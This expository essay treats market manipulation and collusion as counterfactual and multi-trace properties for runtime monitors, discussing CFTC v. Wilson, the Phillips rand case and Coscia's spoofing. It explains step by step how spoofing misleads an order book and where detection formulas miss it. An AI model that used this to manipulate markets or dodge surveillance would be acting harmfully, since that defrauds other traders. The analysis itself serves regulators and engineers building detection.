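# Market manipulation and collusion as counterfactual and multi-trace properties

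## Traces, temporal formulas and properties of several runs

Market manipulation is conduct that pushes a price away from the level ordinary supply and demand would have set, or that misleads other traders about that level. Collusion is coordination among sellers who ought to compete, usually to keep prices high. Programs now place many of the orders on financial exchanges and set many of the prices in online shops and rental markets. The people who run or regulate these programs would like to supervise them with other programs.

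Computer science has a standard method for such supervision. An engineer writes a rule as a formula about the order of events, and software checks the record of the running program against the formula. This works well for a rule such as "never hold more than 100 contracts", but badly for much of the law on manipulation and collusion, because courts applying it often compare what happened with something outside the record: the price that would otherwise have formed, a rival's likely response to a price cut that nobody made, or the conduct of other accounts. The concepts for distinguishing these cases come mostly from formal verification, the branch of computer science that tests or proves whether systems meet exact specifications.

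### One agent's record

A trace is the time-ordered record of one run of a system. Suppose a program trades wheat futures (contracts to buy or sell wheat at a later date), and one short run produces the following log. A positive position means the program has bought contracts it has not yet sold.

| Step | Time | Event | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 s | Places order A, buy 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 s | Order A fills | +20 |
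| 2 | 1.0 s | Places order B, sell 60 | +20 |
| 3 | 1.7 s | Cancels order B | +20 |
| 4 | 5.0 s | Places order C, buy 50 | +20 |
| 5 | 8.2 s | Order C fills | +70 |

A temporal formula is a statement about the order of events in one trace. The usual language for such formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), and Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, describe its four operators: "always" (written G), "eventually" (F), "next" (X) and "until" (U). "p until q" holds at a step if q holds then or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that. A position limit needs only one operator:

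G (−100 ≤ position ≤ 100)

The log satisfies it, since the position never goes above 70.

A second rule might require every large order to rest on the exchange for at least d seconds. Let "large" mean 50 contracts or more, and let d be 2. Plain LTL counts steps and knows nothing of seconds, so the rule needs a timed variant such as metric temporal logic, which attaches an interval to an operator. For each order n:

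G (place-large(n) → G[0,2) not cancel(n))

The agent must not cancel a large order within two seconds of placing it. Order C passes, but order B fails because the agent cancelled it after 0.7 seconds.

Writing the rule as a formula requires deciding whether an order has "rested" long enough if another trader fills it after half a second, which the English wording does not settle. The formula treats only a cancellation as a breach, because a trader cannot prevent a fill. Sogokon and colleagues report that researchers who formalized the German overtaking rules similarly had to define "endangered" exactly first.

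Software can check both formulas while the agent trades. A runtime monitor watches a running system and reports violations of a specification. Given the resting rule, it would raise an alarm at 1.7 seconds, and nothing the agent did afterwards could undo the breach. A runtime enforcer also blocks or changes actions so that the specification holds. It might keep order B on the exchange until 3.0 seconds despite the agent's cancellation, or reject any order that could carry the position past 100 contracts. Shields, which override a learning agent's unsafe actions, and normative supervisors, which similarly enforce legal or ethical norms, are both runtime enforcers.

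### Why some rules are not about single runs

Both of these rules judge each run by itself. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) formalizes this idea by modeling a system as the set T of all traces it can produce. A trace property is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it when all its traces are in P (T ⊆ P). For the position limit, P contains every trace on which the position stays between −100 and 100.

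A hyperproperty is a set H of sets of traces. Each member of H represents an acceptable system, whereas each member of a trace property is an acceptable run. A system with trace set T satisfies H when T ∈ H. Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P. Some hyperproperties have no equivalent trace property, and a very small pricing program is enough to prove this.

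Suppose a shop's program reads one secret bit, perhaps whether a rival has run out of stock, and then posts a price. Under the rule, the price may not depend on the bit. Consider three versions of the program:

- Program A produces only the trace (secret 0, price 10).
- Program B produces only the trace (secret 1, price 12).
- Program C produces both traces.

A and B both comply, since neither one's price ever varies. C does not comply, because anyone who sees its price can infer the secret. Suppose that some trace property P captured the rule. P would have to contain (secret 0, price 10) because A complies, and (secret 1, price 12) because B complies. But these are the two traces of C, so C would satisfy P while breaking the rule. Therefore no trace property captures the rule, and any test that examines runs one at a time and passes A and B will also pass C.

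The argument still holds if the rule applies only to programs that can handle both values of the bit, which would exclude A and B because each receives only one value. A program that always charges 10 complies, and so does a program that always charges 12. A trace property that both programs satisfy must contain all four combinations of bit and price. C therefore satisfies it too, even though C handles both values and sets its price according to the secret bit.

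### A formula about two runs

A formula has to mention two runs at once to state the rule that C breaks. HyperLTL, a logic that dates from 2014, makes this possible. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys it and its descendants. A HyperLTL formula begins with quantifiers over the traces of the system, each either ∀π ("for every trace π") or ∃π ("there is a trace π"). The rest is an ordinary LTL formula, except that each basic statement names the trace it concerns, so price(π) is the price on trace π. The temporal operators advance through all the named traces together, one step at a time.

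Finkbeiner (2021), in *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives a formula for noninterference, the requirement that a secret input leave no mark on a public output. With the secret bit as input and the price as output, it becomes:

∀π. ∀π′. G (public(π) = public(π′)) → G (price(π) = price(π′))

Here "public" covers every input other than the secret bit, such as the shop's own costs. The formula requires that any two runs that agree on the public inputs at every step also agree on the price at every step. Program C has no public inputs, so any two of its runs trivially agree on them. C fails because its runs π (secret 0, price 10) and π′ (secret 1, price 12) have different prices. Program A passes because it has only one trace, which agrees with itself.

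The condition in this formula covers the whole run, so two runs may post different prices on Monday if their costs differ on Friday. A monitor watching on Tuesday could not report a breach, since the costs might still differ on Friday. Finkbeiner's survey contains a stricter pattern, in which the outputs must agree at least until the permitted inputs first differ. Under that pattern, a finite stretch of two runs can prove a breach, whatever happens later. Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements 2-safety and prove that an engineer can reduce them to ordinary trace properties by running two copies of the program side by side and recording one trace of pairs. This construction, called self-composition, requires the program itself, or at least the ability to run it again.

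Formulas that mix "for every" with "there is" are harder to monitor. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) explains that a monitor with no further knowledge of the system cannot determine whether a missing run will appear later.

A real pricing program would face requirements on each run and on the set of runs as a whole. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (Beutner, Carral and colleagues, 2022) treats a specification as a pair of formulas, one in LTL for the first kind of requirement and one in HyperLTL for the second.

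### Averages and probabilities

The secret-bit rule cannot be tested trace by trace because two compliant programs can combine into one that breaks the rule. A cap on an average cannot be tested this way either, because removing runs from a compliant program can produce one that breaks the cap. Suppose a regulator caps a seller's average markup, the price minus the cost, at 3 dollars over all runs. A program with two equally frequent runs, with markups of 1 and 4 dollars, averages 2.50 and complies. A program that produces only the 4-dollar run does not. A trace property that captured the cap would have to contain both runs of the first program, so it would also pass the second.

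Clarkson and Schneider use a server's response times as an example. A one-second limit on the mean response time within each execution is a trace property, because each execution can be checked on its own, but the same limit on the mean over all executions is a hyperproperty. Observing only slow executions can't prove that a system violates the limit on the overall mean, because enough quick ones could still bring that mean down.

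A set of traces records which runs are possible but not how often each occurs, which matters when a program randomizes. A program that tosses a coin to choose a price of 10 or 12 and ignores the secret bit reveals nothing through its prices. It still fails the noninterference formula, because two of its runs can share every public input and differ in price. HyperLTL can express the weaker requirement that for any two runs there is a third with the secret of the first and the price of the second. The coin-tossing program meets this requirement, but so does a program that charges 12 in half of its runs when the bit is 0 and in nine-tenths of them when the bit is 1, and an observer who sees enough of that program's prices will learn the secret.

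Probabilistic hyperlogics close this gap by comparing frequencies. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, work with Markov chains, models in which fixed probabilities govern each move from one state to the next. Their formulas quantify over states, and can require an event to be equally likely from each of two starting points:

∀σ. ∀σ′. (start(σ) and start(σ′)) → P(F price-12(σ)) = P(F price-12(σ′))

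P stands for probability. If σ is the starting state with secret 0 and σ′ the one with secret 1, the coin-tossing program meets the requirement and the program with the lopsided frequencies does not. HyperLTL cannot express such requirements, but they are still hyperproperties in the general sense, because Clarkson and Schneider show how to encode the probabilities in the states of the traces.

Markov chains do not represent an agent's choices. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) adds them, together with quantifiers over policies, which are complete plans for making those choices. In one of its examples, a car enters the opposite lane while another car approaches. To express that this maneuver raises the chance of an accident, the formula requires two policies that differ only in the maneuver, and a higher probability of an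 accident under the policy that includes it. If a large late order replaced the maneuver and a price jump replaced the accident, the same formula would be a plausible first definition of price impact. The logic is so expressive that no algorithm can decide all of its formulas. In both probabilistic logics, the probabilities come from a model of the system, whereas a log of actual runs yields only estimates.

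### Runs that never happened

A regulator can compare two policies to learn what a kind of order tends to do. But a lawsuit is usually about a particular order on a particular day, so deciding it requires a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if a specified fact had been different.

One way to define counterfactuals is by intervention. It needs a model with an equation for each variable, which fixes the variable's value in terms of the others. To find out what would have happened without a trader's purchase, replace the equation for the purchase with "no purchase", leave every other equation alone, and recompute. Say that the price jumps if the trader buys heavily or if news of a bad harvest arrives:

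jump = purchase or news

Intervening to remove the purchase also removes the price jump on a day without news, but not on a day with news. The trader's log of orders, fills and prices can be identical on both days because it doesn't record the news, so we can't determine from the log alone whether the jump depended on the purchase.

The other definition goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who analyzed counterfactuals through possible worlds in 1973. Roughly, "if φ had been true, ψ would have been true" holds when, among the worlds where φ is true, ψ is true in those most like the actual one. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) adapts this definition by using traces as worlds and temporal formulas as φ and ψ. Trace A is at least as close to the actual run as trace B if every departure from that run in A also occurs in B.

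Their running example is an elevator that shuttles between the bottom and middle floors of a three-story building. If it had at some point moved up twice in a row, it would have reached the top floor, wherever in the run the extra upward move came. It is false that it would have been at the top two steps after the start, since the double move could have come later. But it *might* have been there by then, because it is in one of the closest alternative runs.

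Lewis's original definition assumes that any two worlds can be ranked by their closeness to the actual one, which is not true of traces. Changing the first action does not include changing the second, or the reverse, so there can be several closest alternatives with no ranking among them. Finkbeiner and Siber therefore add a stricter "would", which has to hold along every line of approach to the actual run. Sometimes there is no closest alternative at all, as Lewis had already pointed out. Suppose the elevator had eventually moved only downward. For any run that fits this description, there is a closer one in which the final descent starts later. Lewis's definition therefore requires a threshold, meaning a world that fits the supposition and is close enough that the conclusion also holds in every closer world that fits it. Finkbeiner and Siber keep this threshold, and their stricter "would"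 requires one on each line of approach.

In a market, the result depends heavily on what counts as a departure. The elevator example counts only changed actions and lets the mechanics of the building determine the floors. The natural equivalent counts changes to the agent's orders and lets a model of the market determine the prices. A specification that also counted every changed price would favor alternatives that left the price unchanged, so it would tend to acquit the agent.

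Under either definition, the alternative run may lie outside T, the set of everything the system produces. For example, a trading program's code may always buy in the last minute of the day. A court may want to know the closing price without that purchase, but no run of the program omits it. HyperLTL quantifiers range only over T, so they cannot pick out the run the court needs. Finkbeiner and Siber avoid this problem by letting whoever writes the specification choose the universe of traces. To represent an intervention, they give each variable a switch that overrides its equation, and the universe then includes runs with the switch on, which the unmodified system lacks. They prove that an algorithm can decide whether a counterfactual holds on a given trace if the trace ends in a repeating loop and formulas in a suitable temporal logic define both the universe and the measure of closeness.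 The record of one run can therefore be enough to check a counterfactual, but someone must also supply and defend a model.

Chalupa and colleagues make the corresponding distinction for monitors, between observed traces, which come from the system, and constructed traces, which the specification builds for comparison using a function called the generator. One of their examples is a correctness condition for data shared by several processes. It requires operations that overlapped in time to give results consistent with some ordering in which they ran one after another. The monitor builds the candidate orderings itself, although the system may never have executed any of them.

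### Four ways to reach beyond one agent's trace

A rule on manipulation or collusion can outrun a single agent's trace in four ways, each of which calls for different evidence.

| What the rule involves | Invented example | What a monitor needs besides one agent's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between runs | Runs with the same public inputs post the same prices | Other runs of the same system |
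| Comparison with a run that never happened | The closing price is no higher than it would have been without the agent's last order | A model or generator that supplies the missing run |
| One run recorded in several places | No owner sells from one account to another of the same owner's accounts | The other accounts' records of that run |
| Averages over many agents or runs | The average markup across all sellers stays below 3 dollars | Data on the whole population, and a way to weight it |

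A joint trace merges the records of several accounts, venues or agents into a single trace. It can look like the result of self-composition, since both place several columns of events side by side. The columns of a self-composed record come from separate runs, so nothing in one could have influenced another, whereas the columns of a joint trace come from accounts that traded in the same market at the same time. Once an investigator has the joint trace, a ban on trading with oneself is an ordinary trace property that an LTL monitor can check.

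A rule may compare today's run directly with yesterday's, because both happened. But anyone who uses yesterday's closing price as evidence of what today's would have been without the agent's order is making a counterfactual claim. That claim holds only if nothing else that moves the price has changed since.

A limit on an average can be a hyperproperty or a trace property, depending on what is averaged. A limit on the average over all runs of one program is a hyperproperty, as noninterference is, but no pair of runs can refute it. When the average is taken over all the sellers in one market on one day, the limit is a trace property of their joint trace. It still differs in practice from a ban on trading with oneself, because an investigator who finds the average too high has not yet identified anyone who did something wrong.

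A single prohibition may also need more than one row of the table. To show that two linked accounts together raised a price, an investigator needs to compare their joint trace with a run in which neither traded.

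## CFTC v. Wilson: was the price artificial?

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates U.S. derivatives markets, spent five years trying to prove that a Chicago trading firm had manipulated the price of a little-used interest rate contract. Don Wilson, who ran the firm, admitted trying to move the price, and he had succeeded. The CFTC still lost because it could not show that the resulting price was artificial.

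### The four elements

US commodities law has a traditional test for price manipulation, which appears in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Phillips* (2025). The government must prove that:

1. the defendant had the ability to influence market prices;
2. an artificial price existed;
3. the defendant caused it; and
4. the defendant specifically intended to cause it.

An artificial price is one that does not reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand. Most of that wording comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Cargill, Incorporated v. Hardin* (1971). The Secretary of Agriculture had found that the grain company Cargill and four of its officers manipulated the price of wheat futures for delivery in May 1963. Trading in these contracts ended on May 21. Anyone who had sold one and not bought it back by then had until May 31 to deliver wheat of the right grade in the Chicago area. Traders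 closed out about 99 percent of such contracts without delivery, so few sellers kept wheat on hand. Cargill held many purchase contracts and also owned most of the suitable wheat in Chicago, so the remaining sellers had almost nobody else to buy from.

The Eighth Circuit upheld the finding. It asked whether Cargill's deliberate conduct had produced a price that did not reflect "basic forces of supply and demand". The court explained that in a properly working market, the price of a wheat future at the close of trading nearly matches the price of the physical wheat that a seller could deliver. Wheat prices in other places and years therefore provided a baseline that did not depend on Cargill's trading.

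The word "legitimate" came from the CFTC's 1982 decision in the Indiana Farm Bureau cooperative case. The commissioners advised looking less at the final price than at the factors behind it. They reasoned that the price was artificial if one of those factors was illegitimate. This left two ways to prove the second element, and the CFTC tried both against Wilson. An investigator can compare the price with some proper level, or look for an improper cause without making that comparison.

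### How the bids set the price

In an interest rate swap, one party pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and receives a rate that moves with the market. Wilson's firm, DRW, traded a futures version of this swap. The price of the contract was the fixed rate, and a buyer gained when that rate rose. At the end of each day the exchange's clearinghouse set a settlement price, and whichever side had lost money since the previous day paid the other the difference in cash, a payment called margin.

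The clearinghouse used any trades in the contract from a 15-minute window near the end of the trading day. If there were no trades, it used the bids and offers open on the exchange in that window. If there were no bids or offers either, it used the rate on ordinary swaps, which banks arrange with one another outside the exchange.

DRW had noticed that this borrowed rate was too low, because the daily payments favored the buyer. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to receive $100 in margin as interest rates rise to 4 percent and to pay $100 as they fall to 2 percent. The buyer can lend the $100 received at 4 percent and have $104 after a year, or borrow the $100 owed at 2 percent and owe $102. The margin payments cancel on average, but the difference in interest leaves the buyer an average of $1 ahead. Ordinary swaps did not have this advantage, because a party that held the other's margin had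 to pay interest on it. A buyer who understood the difference would therefore accept a higher fixed rate on the futures contract than on an ordinary swap.

DRW bought the contract in 2010 from firms that apparently had not understood this. Between January and August 2011, it placed bids above the ordinary swap rate during the settlement window. Sellers rarely accepted these bids, but the bids raised the settlement price and therefore the margin that DRW's counterparties had to pay. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the CFTC alleged that DRW made at least $20 million in unlawful profits this way.

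The CFTC sued in November 2013. Judge Analisa Torres of the Southern District of New York let the case go ahead in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Com'n v. Wilson* (2014) and later refused to decide it without a trial. Judge Richard Sullivan then took over, heard four days of evidence without a jury in December 2016, and ruled for Wilson and DRW on November 30, 2018.

### Two baselines for one price

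In an example with invented numbers, ordinary swaps trade at 3.00 percent. A trader who already holds a large position as a buyer bids 3.10 percent for the futures contract during the settlement window. Nobody else bids and nobody sells, so the contract settles at 3.10 percent. Because of the margin advantage, an informed buyer would pay up to 3.25 percent.

| Baseline | Level | Settlement minus baseline | Too high? |
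|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement without the trader's bid | 3.00% | +0.10 | Yes |
| What an informed buyer would pay | 3.25% | −0.15 | No |

A runtime monitor could check either comparison with the same temporal formula:

G (settled → price − baseline ≤ 0.05)

The formula allows a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points. The result depends on the baseline, which somebody has to supply. Suppose this exchange made the holder of margin pay interest on it, as with ordinary swaps. An informed buyer would then offer only 3.00 percent, and the settlement price would be too high on both comparisons, even though the trader's log would be the same.

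The first baseline is unusually easy to compute here because a generator can delete the trader's bids from the record and apply the exchange's settlement rule to what remains. The constructed trace is reliable as long as nobody else would have bid in the trader's place. In a busier market, such as the Indian index options in the Jane Street case, other traders' reactions would also affect the baseline.

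To calculate the second baseline, an analyst needs a model of the contract's value, which deleting bids cannot provide. The model must include an estimate of how much interest rates will vary, because the advantage from margin grows with that variation. One could also describe this baseline as a counterfactual, the price that would have formed if all the traders had understood the contract. But that counterfactual changes what other people knew, whereas the first baseline changes only what the defendant did.

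The CFTC treated DRW's bids as a departure from the correct price. Judge Sullivan accepted that the contract was worth more than an ordinary swap, and held that the CFTC had not shown that the bids pushed the settlement price above that higher value. He added that it is not illegal to understand a product better than one's counterparties do.

The CFTC's baseline had some merit because it requires no theory of value and stops a trader from using a private model to excuse every push on the price. But if "artificial" just means "different from the price without the defendant's trades", every purchase large enough to move a market creates an artificial price, and the second element adds nothing to the third. In this contract, moreover, the clearinghouse had copied the price without DRW's bids from a different product, so that price did not reflect supply and demand for the contract itself. The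 judge therefore had good reason to doubt that it was the natural price.

### Can intent make a price artificial?

The CFTC's other argument, which needed no baseline, was that someone who bids in order to move a price is not a legitimate source of demand, so any price that such a bid moves is artificial. The emphasis on causes in the Indiana Farm Bureau decision seems to encourage this reasoning. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2018) described the argument as the CFTC's long-held position and noted that the court expressly rejected it. Sullivan objected that the argument is circular.

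The fourth element requires an intent to cause an artificial price. If an artificial price is one that somebody moved with that intent, the definition is circular. A trader can't use it to determine whether a planned bid is lawful, because the bid is manipulative if the trader intends to cause an artificial price, but whether the price would be artificial depends on the trader's intent.

The CFTC could break the circle by requiring only an intent to *move* the price. This version is coherent, but it makes the second element redundant, since anyone who moves a price on purpose then creates an artificial one by definition. It would also cover much harmless trading. An investor who thinks a contract is too cheap may bid for it openly, partly hoping that other traders will notice and the price will rise. On the CFTC's theory, that investor is a manipulator even if the belief is correct and the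 new price is more accurate than the old one.

The claim of attempted manipulation also failed. It required the CFTC to prove an intent to create an artificial price, even if none existed, and Sullivan accepted that DRW had believed its bids were moving the price toward the contract's real worth. In *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation*, Aitan Goelman, a former head of enforcement at the CFTC, stressed that Wilson had admitted trying to move the price. The CFTC announced on February 27, 2019, that it would not appeal, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Declines To Appeal Ruling That It Failed To Prove Artificiality* (2019).

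An older case better illustrates a sounder idea behind the CFTC's argument. The United States Department of Agriculture (1971), which then regulated futures, considered the conduct of David Henner, a trader who had bought egg futures at the very end of a trading day for more than he needed to pay. The hearing examiner recommended clearing Henner, partly on the view that artificial prices correct themselves because other traders take the other side. The department's judicial officer disagreed and found manipulation. A buyer ordinarily wants a low price, so one who deliberately pays too much probably has a purpose other than acquiring what he is buying.

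This way of inferring an improper purpose from the terms of the trade did not fit DRW. Any seller could have accepted DRW's bids, unlike in spoofing, where a trader places orders intending to cancel them. DRW also estimated that it would have made money on every accepted bid.

### What economists would measure

Economists have tried to define manipulation without using the word "artificial". The economist Craig Pirrong treats the classic cases as abuses of market power. A trader buys more contracts than sellers can cheaply satisfy and insists on delivery. Sellers must then ship in expensive extra supplies or pay the trader to release them from their contracts. His baseline is the price that would have formed if many small buyers had held the same contracts, since none of them could have gained by demanding more deliveries than they could use.

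Nobody can observe that price, but a squeeze of this kind leaves recognizable signs. The price for immediate delivery jumps relative to prices for later months and at other locations. Unusually large quantities of the commodity arrive at the delivery point, and the price falls when the trader behind the squeeze has to sell them. In a 2004 study, Pirrong looked for these signs in soybean futures, which the Italian company Ferruzzi had bought on a huge scale in 1989. Checking for them requires data on stocks, shipments and prices from other places and years, which a trader's own log doesn't contain.

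Courts can use evidence of this kind. In *In re Term Commodities Cotton Futures Litigation*, traders accused a cotton merchant of demanding delivery of expensive exchange-approved cotton although cheaper cotton was available elsewhere. The judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find that the merchant had caused artificial prices. Pirrong's definition is much less useful against DRW, because DRW controlled no scarce supply and other firms were free to sell the contract at DRW's price.

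In *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation* (2008), Albert Kyle and S. Viswanathan propose calling a trading strategy illegal manipulation only if the trader intends a scheme that both makes prices less accurate as guides to how people should use resources and makes the market less liquid, so that others find it harder to trade away their risks. In the invented example, the bid reduces the pricing error from 0.25 to 0.15 percentage points. Because the bid makes the price more accurate, it would not be illegal manipulation under their definition, whatever its effect on liquidity.

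Their definition explains well why the DRW case looked weak, but a monitor would struggle to apply it. Measuring the error requires the informed value of 3.25 percent, which was the point in dispute. Measuring the harm to liquidity requires a second counterfactual, which is how easily others could have traded without the scheme. An exchange can record the gap between bids and offers before and after a suspicious trade, but news may have widened the gap.

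A more practical test is whether a trade loses money by itself but makes money through another position. Shaun Ledgerwood and Paul Carpenter set it out in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2012). Suppose a trader who already holds Q contracts buys q more at d above their worth, which raises the settlement price by m. The new purchases lose q × d, and the old position gains Q × m. With 10 new contracts, 1,000 old ones and d equal to m, the gain is 100 times the loss. Henner's overpayment looks like the losing trade in such a scheme.

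To apply this test, an investigator needs the record of the trader's other position and an estimate of what the purchased contracts were worth, in addition to the record of the suspicious trades. If the trader holds the other position through another broker, the investigator must first build a joint trace, and linking the two positions then takes only arithmetic. The estimate is needed to tell whether the trader overpaid. A bid of 3.10 percent loses 0.10 percentage points if the contract is worth 3.00 percent and gains 0.15 if it is worth 3.25 percent. The test therefore helps explain a trader's motive, but it still requires a choice of baseline. When no seller accepted a bid, as with most of DRW's, the investigator must also ask what the trader would have lost if a seller had accepted it.

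### A fraud rule without an artificial price

Prosecutors have partly solved the problem by using a different law. In August 2025, Beville and Rahill observed in *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud* that prosecutors often look for other charges because artificial prices are hard to prove, especially when the effect is brief or other market activity obscures it. Five days later, the Second Circuit made one such charge considerably safer to bring.

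The case concerned Neil Phillips, who co-founded a British hedge fund. In October 2017 the fund paid about $2 million for an option that would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand at any moment before January 2, 2018. By late December the dollar had fallen only as far as 12.52. In the early hours of December 26, with American and European markets closed, Phillips told a banker in Singapore to sell dollars for rand at whatever price buyers were offering. The first $25 million moved the rate from about 12.58 to 12.5675. Phillips told the banker that the aim was to trade through 12.50, and sold $725 million in less than an hour. When the rate reached 12.499, he told the banker to stop and asked for proof of the price.

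A jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud. On appeal, he argued that the jury should have been required to find that the exchange rate was artificial. The Second Circuit disagreed, because Congress had changed the statute in 2010. The CFTC now has two rules, which it issued in July 2011, too late to cover most of DRW's bids. Rule 180.2 forbids price manipulation and keeps the four elements. Rule 180.1 forbids manipulative or deceptive schemes, in wording that closely follows the ban on securities fraud. Under Rule 180.1, the government must prove fraudulent intent, but not that the scheme affected any price.

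The ruling did not change the meaning of "artificial price", but it reduced the number of cases in which the government has to prove one. Phillips asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction. The petition from his lawyers at Hecker Fink (2026) asked whether the law covered his currency trades and whether it reached a foreign fund, but it did not raise the artificial-price issue. *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal* (Lambert, 2026) reported in June that the Court had declined to hear the case.

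The facts also show that the test of a losing trade can give different results depending on when the trades are valued. The rate soon rebounded to 12.545 on December 26. Even if Phillips had sold every dollar at 12.499, the worst rate of the night, buying them back at 12.545 would have cost the fund about $2.7 million, far less than the $20 million payout. But by December 28 the rate was 12.2678, and the same rand would have bought back all the dollars with more than $13 million left over. An investigator therefore has to judge the trades by what Phillips could have expected when he made them.

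The option had not yet expired on December 28, so the later fall would probably have made it pay out even without the trades of December 26, unless those trades were still holding the rate down. Under a rule that compared payouts with and without the trades, a court might therefore find no difference. Rule 180.1 avoids this problem because it does not require proof of what the exchange rate would have done without the trades.

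The trial judge in Phillips's case used a counterfactual about the trader instead, telling the jury that the trades were manipulative if Phillips would not have made them at those times and in those amounts "but for an intent to deceive". Phillips argued that deception had to be the only purpose, but the Second Circuit rejected that stricter standard. The jury had phone calls and chat messages in which Phillips explained what he was doing. It also knew that the fund sold most of the rand within hours of triggering a second option on December 28.

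A trading program may leave no such messages, but an investigator can rerun it on the same market data with the option deleted from its inputs and see whether it still sells $725 million. This resembles the noninterference test, with the option in place of the secret bit. The program's own sales move the rate, and the two runs soon face different markets, so the formula should require equal orders only until the market data first differ. A program that traded as Phillips did would violate the formula with its first sale of $25 million.

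Honest programs would also fail, because traders have good reasons to let one position influence another. Phillips gave such a reason in his defense. The option gained value as the rand strengthened, and a fund that expected further gains would need to buy rand to replace that exposure once the option had paid out. The jury evidently did not believe that this was why Phillips traded, and a government expert testified that the pattern of sales did not fit such a strategy. But some funds do trade for this reason, and their orders would change if someone deleted the option. An investigator can use the replay to establish that the option caused the sales, but would still have to find out whether the program was replacing an exposure or trying to trigger the payout.

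## Spoofing: a ban that one trader's record can nearly express

The 2010 reform that later helped prosecutors convict Phillips also outlawed spoofing, which means placing orders while planning to cancel them, usually to mislead others about supply or demand. Most of the evidence is in the trader's own record of orders, so a monitor that checks a single trace is more likely to detect spoofing than most other kinds of manipulation.

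### How spoofing works

An exchange's order book lists the open buy and sell orders at each price. Suppose a trader who owns 5 contracts decides to sell them when the book looks like this.

| Price | Buy orders | Sell orders |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | – | 50 |
| 101 | – | 40 |
| 100 | 45 | – |
| 99 | 50 | – |

The trader could sell immediately at 100 but instead offers the 5 contracts at 101 and then places an order to buy 300 at 99. The book now holds buy orders for 395 contracts and sell orders for 95. Other traders, many of them programs, take this as a sign that the price will rise and hurry to buy everything on offer at 101. The trader sells the 5 contracts and cancels the order for 300.

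Nasdaq data support the idea behind this trick. In *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, García Arenas (2025) found that a sell order is most likely to fill when buy orders dominate the book.

Congress defined spoofing as placing a buy or sell order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The offense is complete once a trader places such an order. Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, noted that a conviction requires no proof of market manipulation. Prosecutors therefore do not need to prove an artificial price, which the CFTC failed to prove against Wilson.

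### The pattern as a formula

The usual pattern is a large order on one side of the book, a trade on the other, and then a quick cancellation. For each order n, a monitor could check:

G not (place-large-buy(n) and F (sale and F[0,d] cancel(n)))

The trader must not place a large buy order, then sell, and then cancel the buy order within d seconds of the sale. A mirror-image formula covers large sell orders. If "large" means 50 contracts or more and d is 2, the trader in the example breaches the rule when canceling the order for 300. The wheat program's order B broke the resting rule but doesn't break this one, because the program bought nothing while the order was open.

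The monitor would flag some honest traders. A market maker offers to buy and to sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. Suppose one bids for 60 contracts at 100 and offers 60 at 101. A customer buys 20, which suggests the price is rising, so the market maker cancels both orders half a second later and replaces them with orders at 101 and 102. The monitor reports a breach, although the market maker would gladly have bought at 100 if a seller had arrived first.

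The formula also misses any spoofer whose trick fails. Suppose nobody reacts to the order for 300, and the trader cancels it with the 5 contracts still unsold. The monitor reports nothing because there was no sale, but the trader has still broken the law. Some spoofers do not want a trade on the other side at all. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) cites CFTC guidance that lists overloading a quotation system and delaying other people's trades among the possible motives.

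Stricter definitions reduce false alarms. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) defines several such rules for a simulated exchange. One applies only if the order is at least three times the typical quantity at the best prices, sits within three price steps of the best price, and is less than a tenth filled when the trader cancels it. The rules raised no alarms in 100 sessions of an honest large market maker, but an automated search found manipulative strategies that they never flagged. A detector trained on examples caught them all but also flagged the honest market maker in 15 of the 100 sessions. A simpler test, the ratio of orders and cancellations to fills, flagged it in 22.

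### What the trader would have done

Better thresholds can't fully solve the problem, because a spoofer and an honest trader can leave identical traces. If the market had reached the large order, the honest trader would have let it fill, whereas the spoofer would have tried to cancel it.

The trader must intend to cancel the order when placing it. Ripple contrasted spoofing with "fill-or-kill" orders, which the exchange cancels unless it can fill them immediately and in full. A trader who uses one knows that it may not fill but wants it to. Coscia argued that the government was drawing an arbitrary line between orders a trader means to fill in some circumstances and orders a trader means to cancel in some circumstances. Ripple answered that Coscia had always meant to cancel his large orders.

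One can express roughly this difference as a requirement on the set of all of a trading program's runs. For every run in which the program places a large order, there must be another, identical up to that moment, in which other traders begin to fill the order and the program leaves it open. Like the cap on an average markup, this is a hyperproperty with no equivalent trace property. A single log can't refute it either, because the required second run might still appear later.

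But if a program places thousands of large orders and almost none of them fill, an investigator can reasonably conclude that it was designed to keep them from filling. The jury that convicted Michael Coscia heard statistical evidence of this kind.

### United States v. Coscia

Coscia commissioned two programs to trade futures and used them for about ten weeks in 2011. In one round of copper trading, where the smallest price step was 5, a program offered five contracts at 32755, above the market. It then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and the five contracts sold. It bid 32750 for five contracts and placed sell orders for 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. It bought the five contracts and canceled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. The programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

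The formula would have flagged this pattern, but prosecutors also had to prove what Coscia intended. They presented the following figures, among others.

| Measure | Coscia | Other traders |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders that filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | – |
| Large orders that filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | – |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% (high-frequency traders) |
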